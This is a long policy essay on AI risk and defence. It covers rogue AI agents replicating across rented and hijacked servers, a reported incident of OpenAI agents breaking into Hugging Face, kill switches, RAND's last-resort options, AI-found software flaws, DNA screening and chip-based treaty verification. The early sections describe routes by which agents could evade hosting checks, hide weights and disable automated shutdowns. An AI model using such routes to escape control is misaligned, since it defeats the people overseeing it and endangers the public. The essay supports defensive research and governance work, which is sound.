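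Banks and police have never managed to stop online fraud, so governments might do better to focus on the chips that the agents run on. A hosting company can ask who its customers are and what they are running. The agents could evade these checks by renting through shell companies, paying human accomplices or hijacking other people's computers. They could also buy their own chips and spread them over many small sites, but a seller might notice the orders.

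Staying hidden limits how much an AI system can grow. A system on three servers looks like any small business, but one on thousands has to make more purchases, move more money and deal with more people, any of whom might report it. Spreading the work over small, hidden sites also makes it slower and more expensive than doing it in a large data centre.

No single organisation could shut down all of it:

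| Where the agents run | Who could stop them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chips | The developer | Staff may not notice, or may depend on the system |
| Rented servers | Hosting companies, banks and payment firms | False identities, and companies in countries that do not cooperate |
| Hijacked computers | Their owners, security companies and internet providers | Owners may not know |
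| Chips the agents have bought | Police and electricity companies | Small sites look like ordinary businesses |

The people trying to stop the agents would be in a race. Suppose the agents start with 100 servers and earn enough to add a fixed percentage each week, while the authorities shut down another fixed percentage:

| Servers added each week | Servers shut down each week | Servers left after a year |
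|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 23 |
| 15% | 10% | About 600 |
| 15% | 20% | 1 |

The authorities can contain the agents without finding every server at once, as long as they shut servers down faster than the agents can replace them. A small change in either rate decides the outcome. Eradicating the agents is much harder than containing them, because one hidden copy of the weights could restart the spread. If the weights came from a published model, anyone could restart it by downloading the model again.

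Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to AI agents replicating on a large scale. Their conclusion is more plausible for a population of agents that survives than for one that dominates. Leading AI companies have far more chips and newer models, and they can sell those models to the people hunting the agents. Unless the agents could improve themselves, they would face better models every year while still running an old one. Chipmakers and hosting companies would probably also vet customers more carefully once they knew of the threat.

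A spreading AI system would not cause a catastrophe just by surviving. A few hundred servers running agents as able as a competent programmer would resemble a criminal gang, and many of those already exist. The danger would be greater if the agents could do something gangs cannot, such as design a pathogen, or if governments had put similar models in charge of important systems. Replication therefore matters to the closing-window argument mainly because it would make another dangerous capability very hard to withdraw.

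### Kill switches and last resorts

AI companies are already building ways to halt their systems in an emergency, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. These mechanisms work on a company's own servers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told staff that if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdowns, which would make them faster, but agents with administrator access might be able to disable the automated system.

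In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what could still be done if all of this failed. He assumes that a rogue system has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintenance and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the American government. He examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect.

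The first is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each would induce high voltages in electronics on the ground and might destroy them. But each pulse would be strong enough to do this only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the field tenfold, so many data centres might survive.

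Using an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion to stop a spreading AI would probably knock out the power grid, and people would lose the electricity and computers they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. The explosion would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts that a pulse would ever be a viable option.

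Shutting down the internet would stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One way would be to disrupt the routing of traffic between networks. But the US government would have to control nearly all the big companies that form the internet's backbone, and most of them are probably abroad.

Another option would be to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need website names.

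Cutting the internet's physical connections would be more thorough but much slower. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working.

Hospitals, banks, water plants and armed forces depend on the internet, so shutting it down for long would do enormous damage. It would also leave the AI running wherever it already was, and people would have to find and remove every copy without the internet to help them coordinate.

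The third measure is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Some would spread between computers and use up the processing power it needed, a method Vermeer calls "digital vermin". Others would look for its copies and delete them. These tools would be more precise than a nuclear pulse, but nobody has built them or knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent. A self-copying program released in a hurry might also get out of control.

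None of the three is likely to be reliable, and Vermeer concludes that the priority is to prevent such a situation. This supports the closing-window argument for an extremely capable system that has already spread around the world, but not for every system that escapes, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. He thinks those would usually be better when the authorities know where the system is.

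In July 2026, ordinary measures were enough to stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI stopped its tests and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Both companies knew which machines to act on and had the authority to do it. Defenders would have neither that knowledge nor that authority if agents were scattered over rented and hijacked servers in dozens of countries, so the chance to stop a spreading system easily may end well before it reaches every country.

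In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience now to limit what an uncontrolled system could attack. But officials may not know at first which kind they face, or even whether they are dealing with an AI system, a foreign government or a criminal using one. Each calls for a different response.

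*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to assess what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. In a real attack, the authorities could act much faster if they had already agreed who may order a data centre to shut down, what evidence that person needs, and how hospitals would keep working while the data centre was down.

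## Whether defenders can use the time before capabilities spread

Every defence takes time, including deciding in advance who may shut down a data centre. Toner's adaptation buffer is supposed to provide that time. The idea got its first real test in cybersecurity in 2026, when Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking, withheld it from the public and gave defenders access.

### A head start of about twenty weeks

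When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could repair widely used software before attackers had anything similar.

Within weeks, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

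Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, provided that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

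The head start ended around the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. They bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

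The first partners therefore had about twenty weeks, but many other defenders had far less time with a model of this kind. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company added Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to its Claude Security product only on 21 August. Until then, these defenders had to use weaker or more restricted models.

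### More flaws than people can fix

After a model flags a flaw, somebody has to confirm it is real, report it, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than these later steps. This gap is easiest to see in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which volunteers often maintain.

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. Of these, about 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

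A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If that average covers only flaws that already have a fix, it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code did not have to wait for volunteers and moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

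By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes. That is about one fix for every eight flaws, and roughly three fixes a day since April. At that rate, fixing the rest would take about four years. These figures overstate the danger because the count includes minor flaws and some mistaken reports.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German website KIberblick, explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as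 Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so the total benefit could be much larger.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest are of much use to attackers. But the count would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether the project found unimportant flaws or prevented attacks.

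There is better evidence for the complaint that maintainers are wasting time on bad reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that asking a model to find a "problem" takes little effort, while checking its answer takes a lot of time and work.

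The people who check security reports also get tired. The OpenJS Foundation, which coordinates these reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for nearly three weeks in September and October so that its volunteers could rest. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) says that most of this work on JavaScript projects is unpaid. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August could pay for more maintainers, though newcomers would need time to learn the code.

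### Fixes that help attackers

Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Open-source developers often add a fix to their public code days or weeks before users receive it, an interval security researchers call the patch gap. Attackers could always study these fixes, but turning one into a working attack used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open model, only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation and took between 12 and 48 hours. No company running the model blocked the work.

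The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly because the researchers first had to build and test a realistic setup. An attacker would have to spend a similar amount only once and could then reuse or sell the setup. The latest attacks also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, so the result does not apply to every browser.

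Mozilla had been the best example of a defender using its head start, but the experiment shows that a company can find and fix hundreds of flaws and still expose its users for the few days it takes to deliver the fixes. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attack can take only 48 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This works for a company that controls its own releases, but is harder for a project whose code passes through many other organisations.

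### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders faced this problem on a much larger scale. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, and in 2024 an outside audit had reported two problems in one part of its core. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the auditor recalls filing one as a crash, a bug that could stop a program but apparently not let anyone take it over. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs remained because nobody could exploit them. Two years later, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks.

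In early August, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over servers running PHP. A small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a fix, which had to change around 200 files (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

News of the flaws got out on 20 October, when their identification numbers appeared on internet forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning another company released software that already contained the fix, and PHP's developers released emergency patches that day.

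Many organisations closed their websites without waiting to see what attackers would do. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026), the Dutch government took down its main website and DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. Services in Britain, Finland and France closed too.

Attackers had probably started before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. But most of the attacks seem to have failed at first. A security company quoted in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) had seen no successful attack by 21 October.

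On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the flaws had threatened to take down large parts of the internet, but that the world had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks.

That judgement may have been premature. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), published on 4 November, had a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". Intruders who steal data quietly can also go unnoticed for months. PHP's developers no longer update version 8.1 or earlier, so anyone still running those versions has to upgrade or find other protection.

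The defenders used their ten weeks, and without that time the leak would have come before any fix existed. They were also lucky, because if three teams could find the attack separately, a criminal group could have found it too. The closures worked as a last resort because people can manage for a day without a government website, but a hospital that turned off its patient records for a day would put lives at risk.

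### Biological defences

A software company can send a fix around the world overnight. Most defences against an engineered virus need factories, trained staff or new laws.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the cheaper measures. The seller compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many of the largest companies already do this voluntarily, but a would-be attacker can look for one that doesn't.

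Governments have been slow to close this gap. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no American federal law required companies to screen every customer's orders. Britain relied on voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had just proposed making screening compulsory.

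Screening software also needs patches. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This part of biological defence resembles cybersecurity, because defenders could fix the software once they knew the flaw.

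Other defences are slower. Health agencies test wastewater for particular diseases, but detecting an unknown virus requires sequencing much more of the genetic material in each sample, and few places do this routinely. The first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, even though they had studied related viruses for years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Manufacturers would still have to make billions of doses, and some people would refuse them. Governments can stockpile good masks sooner, if they pay for them before an outbreak.

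How urgently defenders need to act depends partly on how much AI helps people with little training, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, even though each expert answered questions in their own speciality.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group,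 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy, but weak evidence about late 2026, when anyone can download models that are more capable in general.

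### Warning time and defence time

| Danger and defence | Warning time | Time the defence takes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking: fix a serious flaw | About 4 to 7 months before open models catch up | 2 weeks on average, longer where reports pile up |
| Hacking: deliver a fix that is already public | 12 to 48 hours in the Firefox experiment | Days or weeks, and never for abandoned software |
| Engineered virus: screen all DNA orders | Began by 2025, end unknown | Years, and still incomplete |
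| Engineered virus: develop a vaccine | Little or none once a new virus is spreading | 326 days for Covid-19, with a goal of 100 |
| AI acting against people | Unknown, possibly none | Unknown |

The time in the first row is enough only if maintainers have few reports to handle. A maintainer who fixes one serious flaw every two weeks gets through about 8 in four months, or 15 in seven. At that rate, a project with 100 serious flaws would still have most of them unfixed when an equally capable open model arrived. More maintainers would help such a project more than a slightly longer delay before release.

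The warning period for biology may be longer. Toner dates its start to 2025, and nobody has published a good estimate of when open models will meaningfully help novices. So far governments have not used the time well. The slow progress on screening is more a political failure than a scientific one, because the basic method already exists.

### Why success in one field says little about the other

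Defenders have an advantage in software that they lack in biology, because they can run the attacker's model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. They can't scan the human immune system for weaknesses and patch it. A vaccine needs clinical trials, and people's bodies take weeks to respond to it, however fast the computers are. Even if Glasswing had fixed every flaw it found, that would be almost no evidence about whether a country could stop a pandemic.

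The long backlog of unfixed software flaws is also no reason to think that controls on biological materials would fail. A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, while making a virus takes laboratory work, which Active Site's trial suggests was still a substantial obstacle in 2025.

Defenders also get far less practice against deliberate pandemics than against hackers. That makes a missed deadline for DNA screening more worrying than a late software update, even if a biological attack is much less likely than a cyberattack.

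### When the AI is the attacker

In both cases, people misuse a model, and defenders get warning time because a careful developer has the capability before criminals do. Hugging Face had no such warning before OpenAI's agents broke in.

Repaired software would still help, because a spreading AI system would find fewer computers to hijack. Precautions that let a hospital survive a ransomware attack might also let it survive an attack by an AI. But an AI system that adapts could look for whatever defenders had missed, and a highly capable one might find ways in that no person would have thought of.

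Defenders also increasingly rely on AI models to find flaws and write fixes. This is sensible against a criminal gang, but if the models themselves might be working against people, someone has to check that they are not hiding flaws or adding new ones. There is no sign that Mythos Preview did either, but human reviewers already cannot keep up with the flaws it reports.

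## Whether governments can still slow AI development

If defenders can't keep up with AI, governments can either help them work faster or slow AI development down. To slow it down, governments need something they can find, count and restrict. Researchers, methods and model weights all cross borders easily, so most proposals rely on controlling chips.

### Chips as the point of control

The few factories that make high-end AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

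Researchers often measure computing power against a common chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth helps inspectors, because huge data centres are hard to hide.

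How hard a secret training run is to hide depends on its size. Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 chips, a run lasting 100 days would need:

| Operations in the run | H100 chips | Electricity | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $9 billion |
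| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $900 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $90 million |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $9 million |

The largest of these runs would use as much electricity as a city, while the smallest would fit in one large room. Controlling chips works well as long as training a dangerous model takes a run near the top of the table.

### Chips outside the biggest data centres

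Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the world's total. An agreement among those three would leave out Google, Meta and everyone else who owns AI chips. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

Even a tiny share of the world's AI chips could be enough for a secret project. If governments could account for 99.9% of the chips running at the end of 2025, the missing 0.1% would still be about 16,000 H100s, which together could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six months.

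Smuggling increases the share of chips that governments can't account for, by an unknown amount. Governments would normally trace chips through sales and financial records, but smuggled chips may not appear in either. Governments might also hide their own chips. Barnett writes that if they expect a ban, they have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and they may refuse to let inspectors count those in military data centres.

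Governments could make new chips much easier to track by requiring manufacturers to build in a mechanism that reports each chip's location. Production is growing so fast that such a rule would soon cover a large part of the world's computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is twice as much as in the previous quarter, and an eighth of all the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. But the rule would not cover the millions of older chips, and 16,000 of them are enough for a large training run.

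The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which could make a slowdown there either easier or harder to verify. In an essay on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should keep it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. With fewer chips, China would have fewer to hide from inspectors. But if export controls push China to make more of its own, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, which they could monitor only with China's consent.

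Chhabra (2025), who works at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese developers can also make up for some of the missing chips by distilling American models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption behind the controls that AI is a race with a single winner. A government that tells its rival it intends to win will find it harder to persuade the rival that both should slow down.

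Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many small sites. In ordinary training, chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results, so slower connections may be enough. Both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this.

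The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. On the assumptions above, one such cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Five clusters could do it in one year, using about $2.5 million worth of chips. A run of 10^26 operations in one year would take 500 clusters and $250 million worth of chips, or more if the slower connections left some chips idle at times. A government could easily afford that, but it would have to buy, power and coordinate 500 sites without anyone noticing.

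### How quickly better methods shrink the task

Better methods move dangerous models down the table of training runs, towards sizes that are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. If a dangerous model needs more than 10^24 operations today, the time until somebody could train one within the limit is:

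years = log(operations needed today ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

For a model that needs 10^27 operations, the first part is log(1,000), or 3. If the operations needed fall sixfold a year, the second part is log(6), or 0.78, and the answer is 3.9 years. The table gives the times for other rates and starting points.

| Yearly gain | From 10^27 | From 10^26 | From 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
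| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 7 months |

The lowest and highest rates are the ends of the range Barnett cites. The middle rate is close to the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many different tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

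The sixtyfold rate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post about how quickly the cost falls for developers matching a level somebody else has already reached. This is the relevant rate for a treaty, which has to stop followers as well as leaders, but the figure is disputed. One respondent considers falls of 16-fold to 26-fold a year reasonable or slightly high for the cost of reaching a given test score, but still thinks the post overestimates progress in the methods themselves.

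Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about 7.2-fold, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline by lowering the limit every year, but they would get little warning of another jump.

The times in the table could also be too short, because some methods help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If many real methods behave like this, anyone restricted to small runs would gain less from them than the measured rates suggest.

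A treaty would probably slow the search for better methods too, because that search takes computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies running experiments that use a lot of computation before they commit to a long training run.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for legal limits

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates of training computation had typically been too high, and that better methods had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

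In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. The user worries that unmonitored hardware may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

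Kaplan's figure is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a Claude model could be one of the most capable in the world and still not count. The European Union's AI Act has more margin because its threshold for extra duties is lower, at 10^25. The proposed treaty's limit is a hundred times lower than California's, so it could still ban training runs like those behind many of the 2026 Claude models. At the sixfold rate, though, it would stop covering such runs about 15 months sooner than if they needed 10^27 operations instead of 10^26.

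The total computation used to train a model also doesn't show what kind of training it was used for. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason through problems step by step. That training probably took less than 10% as much computation as the first stage of training for GPT-4o, so it would barely have changed the total. But it improved the model much more per operation.

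Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train each model with a modest number of operations because it has already used many more in experiments. Governments might therefore slow development more by limiting a company's total computing power than by limiting each training run. The company would find it harder to evade such a limit by splitting its work into smaller runs. But unless inspectors could tell research from ordinary use, the limit would also restrict how many customers the company could serve.

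OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting capability more directly. After the first stage of training, developers can measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it has not seen. Under his proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits on loss and promise not to go below each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

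A limit on loss would still cover a model that reached the same loss with fewer operations, so better training methods would not weaken it as they weaken a limit on operations. But loss does not measure the effects of the later training that teaches a model to reason and act, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks.

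Inspectors can measure a building's electricity use from outside, but to learn a model's loss they have to rely on the company or get access to the model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Regulators who tested only public models would have missed all three.

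### What a verified slowdown would take

Proposals to halt AI development date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* included a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Of these proposals, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explains most fully how countries could check that a rival had stopped.

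Governments would begin by finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Once the chips were in monitored centres, inspectors would need continuous physical access to them until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

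Inspectors would also check how people used the chips. Developers doing permitted medium-sized runs could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them and might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project.

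Monitoring a treaty that restricts AI training only detects cheating. A country that openly broke the treaty would face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt its project. The treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing models, but this means a violator could start a banned training run quickly, leaving other countries less time to respond. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing models.

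Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. It thinks a credible pause needs several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and countries would not wait for a particular event before stopping. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI systems and strong protections against misuse were in place.

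But Anthropic also says verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Like Barnett, it sees a precedent in Cold War arms control, but it says such treaties took decades of work on inspection methods and trust, and "we don't have that long" with AI. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in front.

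### Slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's chief executive has since made a less demanding proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly but need not stop training them. Amodei was worried by how much AI had begun to speed up its own development and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

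He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on research into controlling AI could greatly reduce the risk.

In the first step of his plan, evaluators from outside organisations would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law would prevent this. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

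These evaluators could detect what chip inspectors can't, such as a company whose progress is speeding up even though its training runs stay small. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The evaluators would check these figures. But unless a law requires access, they can only visit companies that let them in, and nobody has arranged anything similar for a secret government project.

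In November Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law, with required risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. This fits awkwardly with the June statement by his company, Anthropic, that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. One can reconcile the two by reading the June offer as conditional on a verification system that Amodei doubts will exist. But the Chinese government, reading both documents, could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would accept a pause even with such a system.

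### What governments have agreed so far

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments' statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not specifically the kind of system that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

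The leaders seem to differ on how serious the danger is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

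An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other. It could also build trust for later inspections. But neither country has agreed to count its chips, admit inspectors or limit training.

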